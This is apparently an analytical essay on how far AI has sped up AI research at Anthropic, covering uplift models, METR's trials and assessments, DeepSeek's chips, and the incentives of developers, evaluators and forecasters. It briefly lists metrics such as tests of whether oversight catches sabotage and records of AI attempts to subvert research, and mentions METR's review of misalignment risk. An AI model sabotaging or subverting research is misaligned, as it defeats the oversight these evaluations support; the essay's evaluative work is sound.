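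Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Some of the extra code also did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Human review of the code has become a new bottleneck.

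### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

In July Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for researcher uplift. He divided research into code and everything else, and assumed that AI speeds up only the code. In his simplest model, a Cobb-Douglas function,

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. He set β at one half, about the median of what people he asked thought reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

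He then varied how well code can stand in for other work, using the more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ. The answer hardly changed:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster shift their time to that other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to eight.

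The result depends much more on β, which Kwa held fixed, though he said a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent only 30 percent of their time coding, uplift in the simplest model would be 8^0.3, or 1.87. Uplift would exceed two only if they had spent more than a third of their time on it.

Another version allows for AI helping more with routine code than with important code. Kwa assumed that if AI made routine code eight times as fast to write, it would make important code only twice as fast to write. Uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

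All these models assume that a line of code is worth the same as before 2025, which Kwa knew was doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Dividing by his middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold rise, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

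Kwa doubted that the wordiness of AI-written code could explain much more than a factor of two, because code per person was only 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. The argument is fair if AI's code didn't keep getting wordier, but Kwa admitted it might have, since researchers who produce more code have less time to read it.

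Engineers may also be writing code of little use. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and "the argument falls apart." In the simplest model, that increase gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush found an uplift of two plausible but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on a single measure.

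Rush's objection is strong because the disagreement is about what the code was worth, which no formula can settle. Anthropic could help by comparing samples of its old and new code. But Kwa's assumptions don't all raise the estimate. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest model would give 3.22. His central estimate of 2.5 is therefore reasonable, but the true figure could be below two.

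Anthropic had said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace. Kwa saw no contradiction, because overall progress also depends on computing power. With labor weighted at 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77, which is below two but hardly well short of it. His central estimate of 1.66 fits Anthropic's statement somewhat better.

### DeepSeek's chips

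In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to one that OpenAI had announced the previous September. The United States had restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022. According to the Institute for Progress, R1 surprised many American policymakers, and some called it a "Sputnik moment". Their surprise suggests that they had expected a shortage of chips to slow Chinese developers more than it did, much as American analysts had expected a uranium shortage to delay the Soviet bomb.

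Many people then concluded the opposite, that developers didn't need many chips. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, in 2,788,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs about $5.6 million, and on the 2,048 chips it used, the training would have taken about 57 days. Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that it was wrong to infer from DeepSeek's efficiency that advanced AI doesn't require huge numbers of chips.

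Outside estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock varied widely. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls, as Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* reports. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, also gave a figure of around 50,000, but for all of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and two versions made for China, the H800 and the H20. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly, while the H20 is much weaker. They counted about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and said that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. If the other 30,000 chips were H20s and each did a fifth of an H100's work, the whole stock would have equaled 26,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have confused the three chips.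 DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it.

*Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, lists 10,000 older A100 chips and an unknown number of H800s for DeepSeek. It calls the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips unsubstantiated.

AI developers seldom disclose how many chips they have or how much computing power a model took, so DeepSeek would probably have said nothing whether it had 10,000 chips or 50,000. Wang nevertheless took its silence as a sign that it was hiding chips. Patel and colleagues reasoned similarly when DeepSeek didn't state how much computing power R1 had taken.

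The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covered only the final training run, not the experiments before it. If that run took the same share of research computing as Denain and Wu later found at the other three companies, the total would have been about $25 million to $58 million, or more if DeepSeek was training other models at the time. Even so, the estimate is a small fraction of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, so DeepSeek seems to have used its computing power efficiently, though it was also building on others' earlier work.

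The chip restrictions were also looser than a count of banned products implied. The Institute for Progress says DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 largely on H800s and H20s, which Nvidia could sell legally at the time. DeepSeek also found ways to need less hardware. Patel and colleagues describe a design that took DeepSeek's engineers several months and cut one of a model's main memory requirements by about 93 percent. They add that training models to reason was still new, so a developer could make large gains with little computing power. A shortage of chips could still have slowed the company, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that such a delay is the most export controls can achieve. R1 alone can't show how much sooner DeepSeek would have finished with more chips.

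### Metrics for automated research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. They grouped the metrics by how someone would collect the data. Sorting them by what they measure groups them differently. Activity here means what people and AI systems do from day to day, whether or not it produces anything useful.

| Kind | Proposed metrics |
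|---|---|
| Capacity | AI scores on research tasks; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; number and performance of researchers; computing's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
| Activity | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; how the company divides its computing power; attempts by AI to subvert research |
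| Output | Reduction in the computing power needed for a given test score; defects in AI's work |

A few metrics fit more than one category. Staff surveys, for example, cover productivity as well as use, but the answers are opinions about output. Several of the other metrics concern oversight more than speed.

Only the reduction in computing power directly measures research progress. It leaves out improvements in the best score a model can reach with any amount of computing power, and it can't be used to tell whether AI or people found the savings. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start by using public sources to estimate headcount and how computing power is divided, which are measures of capacity and activity.

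The metrics are more useful together. Time records could show whether Anthropic's researchers now spend 17 or 83 percent of their time coding, but Kwa's estimate of uplift is nearly the same either way. Records of defects in old and new code would help more, because they could help test his assumption about quality.

Even accurate measures of automation can be a poor guide to research speed. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do most research tasks while one human task, such as choosing the direction of research, still limited the pace of the whole project. If agents worked instantly, raising their share of a project's work from 90 to 99 percent would make the project ten times as fast, although the measured share would rise by only a tenth.

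## Incentives on those who judge AI developers from outside

Outsiders can collect little evidence about research speed without a developer's help. Many people who publish judgments about it also depend on the developers, or on others with an interest in the answer, for money, access or readers. The US Air Force had an obvious interest in high missile estimates, whereas most people who judge AI developers have incentives both to overestimate and to underestimate research speed.

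### Developers as the source

Fast progress attracts investors. Anthropic published figures on its merged code in June 2026, days after it filed to go public, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* notes that the company produced all the figures itself and nobody had audited them. The figures also included results from a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

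Speed can also burden a developer, because crossing a threshold in its safety policy brings new duties. Anthropic writes its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. An update may make a threshold clearer or harder to reach, and an outsider could tell which by applying both versions to the same data.

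Anthropic's public positions don't show whether it would prefer a high or a low figure for research speed. Brinsa recounts that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. A high figure supports that argument and appeals to investors, while a low one postpones the duties, so a critic could find a motive for any figure the company published.

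Statements that go against the company's interests are more informative. In June it warned that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, although investors would have preferred the larger number. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming facts in August that it did not have to disclose, but he adds that this credit assumes it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

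Anthropic also decides what to withhold from outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's November assessment on similar grounds, while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check. The commercial reason is plausible, since a rival could copy a better training method. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing details of training, and a reader can't tell which kind of detail a redaction hides.

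### METR's money and access

Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, but it needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to work with AI companies on regular assessments of whether the industry might lose control of its systems. Without their cooperation, METR would have to rely much more on public evidence.

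METR, which ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, has described this pressure more frankly than its critics have. METR stands by its conclusions, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the work. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author might drop such claims, so these omissions biased the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard.

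The pilot also let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information. Suppose that half of all companies have alarming findings and half of those leave. Of every 100 that start, 25 leave, and 25 of the remaining 75 have alarming findings. A reader who doesn't know about the departures would put the share at a third when it is a half, even if the evaluator has described every remaining company correctly. Nothing suggests that any company left, but the terms would have kept readers from finding out if one had.

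METR's terms changed during the year:

| Work | What METR saw | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February–March | Internal models and other non-public information from four companies | Leave silently or redact its own information, but not block the public report |
| Review of October 20 | The internal version of Anthropic's August risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
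| Review and assessment of November 5 | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic redacted nothing in October and redacted more than half of the most informative evidence in November. The difference is poor evidence that Anthropic had become more secretive, because the October reviewers had seen much less that was worth redacting.

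Anthropic did not use its veto. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims nobody intended) was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. After feedback from Anthropic, they changed some wording and improved their methodology, but did not change any of their conclusions.

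Bot Mutiny lists further pressures that METR disclosed in November. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, though it presumably knew its own figures. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

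METR's funding may create the opposite incentive. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A finding that this process has begun makes such work look more necessary. Donors had committed the money before METR finished the assessment, so that sum could not have depended on the result, but later donations might.

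Alarming reports could help METR raise money but make AI companies less willing to give it access, while reassuring reports could do the reverse. These pressures may not cancel out, because a company can cut off access in a day and donors usually take longer to respond.

### METR's reviews and the factor of two

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR first reviewed this argument in May. It criticized the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which made the models look slightly less capable. A single mistake like this could easily be a slip. More seriously, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including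 its own tests of the model.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) accurately reported this to investors. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

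If the private estimate were 1.95, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.2, the true figure would have a 40 percent chance of being above two. Anthropic's belief that it had probably guessed too high would lower that chance, perhaps to 30 percent. Few people who read "not yet" would guess that the chance was as high as 30 percent. In 1949 Admiral Hillenkoetter likewise chose the more flattering of two accurate comparisons when he told Congress that the forecast of the Soviet bomb had been only a few months out.

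The public wording leaned toward reassurance, but it isn't clear that the threshold caused this. A company that has to say whether it has reached a threshold may write "not yet" because its best estimate is below it. The company also gave METR the private version, which would have been foolish if it were trying to hide the difference. Still, readers of the public report couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two, the threshold that mattered.

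On November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had told investors, in a stock market filing quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" a related threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

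Months passed between "not yet" in August and "may imminently" in the autumn, and Anthropic had newer models by the second statement, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that it told different audiences different stories. It also had a legal reason to be frank with investors, who can sue under American law over a material omission in such a filing.

Cotra and Anthropic could also disagree in good faith about whether the company has crossed the threshold, because the test compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. METR instead used an average over 19 months, and a slow stretch in the earlier period would make its ratio too high for this purpose. If Anthropic's best sustained pace in that period was 17 index points a year, it would have to reach 34 to cross the threshold, and its recent pace is about 29. But the company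 also meets the first part of the test if it only expects progress to double.

In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but did not fully accept the company's case for it. An evaluator afraid of losing access might do this, but so might an honest one if the models were safe and Anthropic had argued badly. METR said in May that Anthropic's own evidence would probably have led it to disagree, which favors the second explanation. A stronger test will come if METR ever concludes that the risk is high.

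### Safety organizations and skeptical academics

Donations could give safety organizations a reason for restraint as well as alarm. People often assume that these organizations profit from alarm, since donors give more to a cause that seems urgent. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a March 2026 newsletter, links to a report that Anthropic employees plan to give away billions and to an examination of where this new AI philanthropy will go. A safety organization that hoped for some of this money would have a reason not to offend Anthropic, since the donors work there and their wealth depends partly on how well the company does.

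Safety researchers' predictions don't consistently lean toward alarm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. A safety organization that thinks a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm may still plan for a high figure, as the quantile rule allows, but it should publish its most likely estimate separately.

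Skeptical academics have reputations tied to what they have written. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, and rapid automation of research would be awkward for anyone with that record. An alarming conclusion would be inconsistent with their earlier work, but they could lose credibility if they reached a reassuring one and events proved it wrong. People who have predicted rapid change face the same problem in reverse.

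In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They doubt predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that test scores overstate how useful AI is, because tests favor tasks with clear answers over the open-ended work of most jobs. They also argue that slow change in people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They therefore want policymakers to focus on making society resilient to AI's failures and misuse.

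Cotra and Mowshowitz expect much faster change. They cite METR's finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and they see no obvious bottleneck. Their main argument is that the speedup could compound. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next one takes six months to build, the one after that takes four months, then 2.7, and so on. The total never passes 18 months, however many models follow. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind points to superintelligence within a year.

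But if each model is also 1.5 times as hard to build as the last, every model takes six months. The two camps therefore disagree partly about whether AI research speeds up faster than it gets harder. METR has measured one increase in pace at one company, which is not enough to settle the question. Mowshowitz adds that the finding matches what the companies had been saying, but that is weak confirmation because METR's data came from one of them.

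They also disagree about open-ended work, and METR's estimate can't settle that either, because it covers well-specified tasks. Some evidence from programming suggests that AI is improving quickly at open-ended work too. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But programmers can at least run code and see what happens, so progress in choosing research directions could be much slower.

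The point about slow organizations is more convincing for hospitals and government offices than for AI developers, whose staff have already reorganized much of their work around agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy is therefore compatible with Cotra's view of Anthropic.

### Investors, journalists and governments

An investor who owns shares in a developer gains if others believe its research is speeding up, and one who has bet against the shares loses. Belief alone can move a lot of money, as the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's results showed. Investors also lose money when they misjudge a company, so they have a reason to be accurate in private, but that reason doesn't apply when someone talks up an investment in public. Investors also care about research speed mainly because it affects profits. Anthropic's research could accelerate while competition lowered its prices,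 and an investor who had judged the speed correctly would still lose money.

News organizations need readers and often run advertising beside their stories. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the Associated Press story about METR's assessment under a summary saying that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary didn't mention that the finding covered only well-specified tasks, or that the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3. These omissions made the finding sound more certain, and a hedged summary might have attracted fewer readers. But a one-sentence summary has little room for qualifications, and omitting the upper figure also made the story less alarming. In August the press had repeated Anthropic's "not yet" because the less definite version was private. Journalists' reliance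 on the company's account probably did more harm than any preference for alarming stories.

A government can be a developer's customer, regulator and opponent at once. Transformer reports that Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March for labeling the company a supply-chain risk, while Google was preparing to supply the Pentagon with AI agents. Officials would find the label easier to defend if Anthropic were not pulling ahead, but any who wanted new powers over AI would benefit from alarm about the technology.

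Officials who raised the alarm could also lose standing. In the same newsletter, its editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that anyone who brought up self-improving AI in Washington or Westminster would probably hear chuckles and jokes about killer robots. By October companies had signed a White House accord on superintelligence and promised to work with outside evaluators, so such ridicule had presumably become less common.

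Companies also try to win favor with the people who judge them. According to Transformer, a group that includes lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly paid for luxury trips on which congressional staff toured AI companies. Anthropic backed a political group that helped a congresswoman defeat a challenger who wanted to block data center construction.

Unlike other outside judges, governments can demand evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. Officials would then no longer depend on the company's goodwill, but they would still have their own interests.

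### What an incentive can and cannot show

An incentive to make a claim weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it false. A neutral observer might call research fast in 90 percent of cases where it is fast and 10 percent of cases where it is slow. If you first thought the two equally likely, her report should raise your estimate that research is fast from 50 to 90 percent. An observer who gains from alarm might call it fast in 98 percent of the fast cases and 49 percent of the slow ones. His report should still raise your estimate, but only to 67 percent.

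If he calls research slow, however, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent, compared with 10 percent if the neutral observer had said it, because people are most believable when they speak against their interests. This reasoning works only if you decide which way an interest points before you hear the claim. Otherwise, you can describe Anthropic's high figures as salesmanship and its low ones as evasion.

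A speaker's evidence and arithmetic can be good even if he would say the same thing whatever the facts were. Tadepalli estimated that AI accounted for less than half of Anthropic's speedup, and concluded that this favors rules restricting the computing power used for research. Someone who dislikes those rules has a reason to check Tadepalli's assumptions, but can refute him only by finding a mistake in them.

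To show that an incentive distorted a judgment, a critic needs evidence that the judgment would have been different without the incentive. The clearest sign would be a conclusion that softened between drafts after a company complained, with no new facts to justify it. METR published both its original and its updated review in May, with an account of the differences, so readers can check for such a change. Another sign would be a source that gave two audiences different answers about the same date. Anthropic's two August texts come closest to this, though they differ more in certainty than in substance.

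A critic could also check whether an evaluator demanded more proof for one conclusion than for the other, or whether its estimates changed when its funding or access did. It would be better still to compare the evaluator with one that had the same evidence but different backers, as with the Air Force and the other American agencies. So far METR has no such counterpart inside Anthropic on research speed. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but a second evaluator would need to examine the same internal records as METR.

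*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that scientists outside the industry can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to developers. Cotra notes that these scientists would be harmed if AI escaped control but gain much less than company staff from faster AI development. Six weeks later, she relied on METR's judgment that AI caused most of Anthropic's speedup, although Anthropic had redacted the reasons. She works at METR and has reason to trust her colleagues, but the redactions prevent outside scientists from judging METR's evaluators as she recommends.

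## Outside estimates of AI research speed compared with later evidence

Garthoff could compare old missile forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets went on to build. Nobody has an equivalent count for AI research. The best later evidence is METR's judgment in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That judgment is also an estimate, so an earlier figure that conflicts with it may still be right.

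### METR's two trials

In early 2025, METR ran the most rigorous of the outside studies. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) contrasts these real tasks with the artificial ones in earlier studies, most of which had found that AI made programmers faster.

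In METR's trial, programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but they thought it had cut their time by about a fifth. The trial gave good evidence about a few programmers using the models of early 2025 and strong reason to be wary of self-reports, but it was weak evidence about the staff of AI developers, who do different work with different tools.

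METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits in 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. In February, METR (2026) called these results unreliable. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

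Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts her total time by 25 percent, from 110 hours to 83. If she withholds the tenth task, the trial will measure a saving of only 10 percent. METR therefore thought its new figures were probably too low.

The time measurements also became unreliable because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR had designed the trial for people who do one job at a time. It noticed the problem itself and proposed other designs, such as running shorter, better-paid trials and giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

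### A survey and a forecasting pilot

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast at their current work but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap is probably due to extra tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI. On one version of the value question, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

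METR received replies from only about 2 percent of the people it emailed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had exaggerated.

For an earlier project, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, METR asked 8 AI experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions, to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress was measured by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the savings from better algorithms. To meet the threshold, effective compute had to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.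 When METR told them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent.

It is too early to score these forecasts, because the period has two years left and METR's November figure uses a later baseline. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did from 2022 to 2024. If so, the average pace in METR's baseline period was already about 1.7 to 2.4 times the 2022 to 2024 pace, and 1.9 times that would be 3.2 to 4.5 times the 2022 to 2024 pace. That would meet the pilot's test if it lasted two years and the index tracked effective compute. But if Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist suggests, this calculation counts the same improvement twice.

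### Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic as 1.4x in January 2026 and 1.6x by the start of April. Redwood Research later published his revised, low-confidence guesses of 1.75x for engineering and 1.55x for all technical labor, in reply to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd accepted about 1.6x for labor and 1.2x for AI progress as a whole.

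In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February 2026, the group concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By April, the group thought coding agents were improving faster than it had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

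The group still underestimated what METR would report. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. Lifland and colleagues later took that 1.7 figure from METR's assessment.

### The estimates on one scale

Greenblatt gave a formula that converts researcher uplift into the speed of overall progress:

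speed of progress = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is his labor weight for algorithms, and the final third is progress from larger training runs. An uplift of 1.55 gives 1.18. He also considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give 1.09 to 1.24. The figure of 1.9 in *AI 2027* already describes algorithms, so only the last step applies: 2/3 × 1.9 + 1/3 = 1.6.

| Date of estimate or data | Source | What the figure describes | Figure | Speedup of overall progress due to AI |
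|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | METR, first trial | Time taken by coding tasks | 19% longer | No fair conversion |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Research on algorithms at the end of 2026 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| August 2025 | METR, pilot | Chance of threefold faster progress before 2029 | 20% and 8% | No fair conversion |
| From August 2025 | METR, second trial | Time taken by coding tasks | 18% and 4% shorter | No fair conversion |
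| February–April 2026 | METR, survey | Value of work; speed of work | 1.4–2; 3 | No fair conversion |
| April 2026 | Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | All technical labor at Anthropic | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Spring 2026 | Todd | Research labor | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November | Under 4% | No fair conversion |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, from METR's assessment | Overall progress at Anthropic | 1.7 | 1.7 |

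The trials studied open-source programmers, and over a third of the survey respondents were academics or students, so neither group can stand in for Anthropic's research staff. The pilot and the August model produced probabilities rather than estimates of research speed.

Even the converted figures aren't exactly comparable. Greenblatt and Todd described the spring of 2026, while METR averaged Anthropic's progress over the year to October and then guessed how much of the current acceleration was due to AI. If AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup implies a speedup of 1.24 to 2.6 from AI alone.

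### Models that improved after the estimate

Greenblatt's April figure may have been right in April. By his formula, a speedup of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 3.7, so uplift would have had to more than double from 1.55 in about six months. Other evidence makes this plausible. Kwa's central estimate for July was 2.5, which is between those two values. Anthropic's staff also informally reported an uplift of about 4 in the spring and about 12 in November. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, an uplift of 1.55 in April would imply about 4.7 in November.

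But if Cotra is right that the current uplift is around ten, it would have had to grow more than sixfold since April, and Greenblatt's estimate was probably too low even when he made it.

Improvement in models is a weaker excuse for errors in forecasts, because forecasters are supposed to allow for it. On January 14, Cotra published predictions for 2026. The next month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative." Greenblatt forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. The AI Futures Project's August model forecast only three months ahead. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible reasons for the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

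These last two forecasts may not be as far off as they appear. METR found a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included other developers' models. If AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, it sped up progress by a factor of 1.32, close to the top of Greenblatt's range. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's doubling, the factor is below 1.5, and the August model was not clearly wrong.

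### Overcorrection after the 2025 trial

Several people cited the 2025 trial when they discounted later reports of large gains. Todd gave it as a reason to doubt the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, and METR relied partly on its own research on self-reports when it criticized an earlier staff survey in May. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the 2026 survey. METR leaned toward thinking that knowing its past results had made the staff's answers more accurate, but acknowledged that they might be relying on those results too much.

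The discount would be an overcorrection if it was larger than the evidence justified. Programmers in the trial believed AI made them about 1.27 times as fast, but it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the staff's figure of 4 by 1.5 gives about 2.7, well above 1.6, so the trial alone didn't justify the lower figure.

But the staff had probably counted tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which was a second reason to discount their figure. In METR's survey, the median answer for value was about half to two thirds of the answer for speed. Applying both discounts to the staff's figure gives 1.2 to 1.8, a range that includes Greenblatt's and Todd's estimates. Those estimates were therefore reasonable in the spring if Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed as badly as open-source programmers had a year earlier, but nobody had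 tested whether they did.

The AI Futures Project's case is less clear. In February it graded AI's help with research as behind the pace of *AI 2027*, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. It discussed METR's slowdown result in the same post, so the trial probably had some influence. Lowering an estimate for early 2025 because of a trial from that period is sensible. Assuming that later models helped as little would be a mistake, but the group responded quickly to better coding agents in its April update, which suggests that it didn't make that assumption.

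Forecasters may now overcorrect. Lifland and colleagues all expect AI able to replace a company's entire research staff in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's assessment as their biggest single reason. Before November, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50 percent chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. Davidson, also surprised by how much AI was speeding up research, made a more moderate revision and still thinks a shortage of computing power could limit progress later.

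### Inputs, incentives and human methods

In the spring, Todd suspected that Mythos was ahead of trend either by chance or because Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. This looked reasonable for one large, expensive model, but METR's later finding about training compute suggests that he overestimated the effect of compute. He had at least said what would change his mind, including whether the next one or two models were also above trend.

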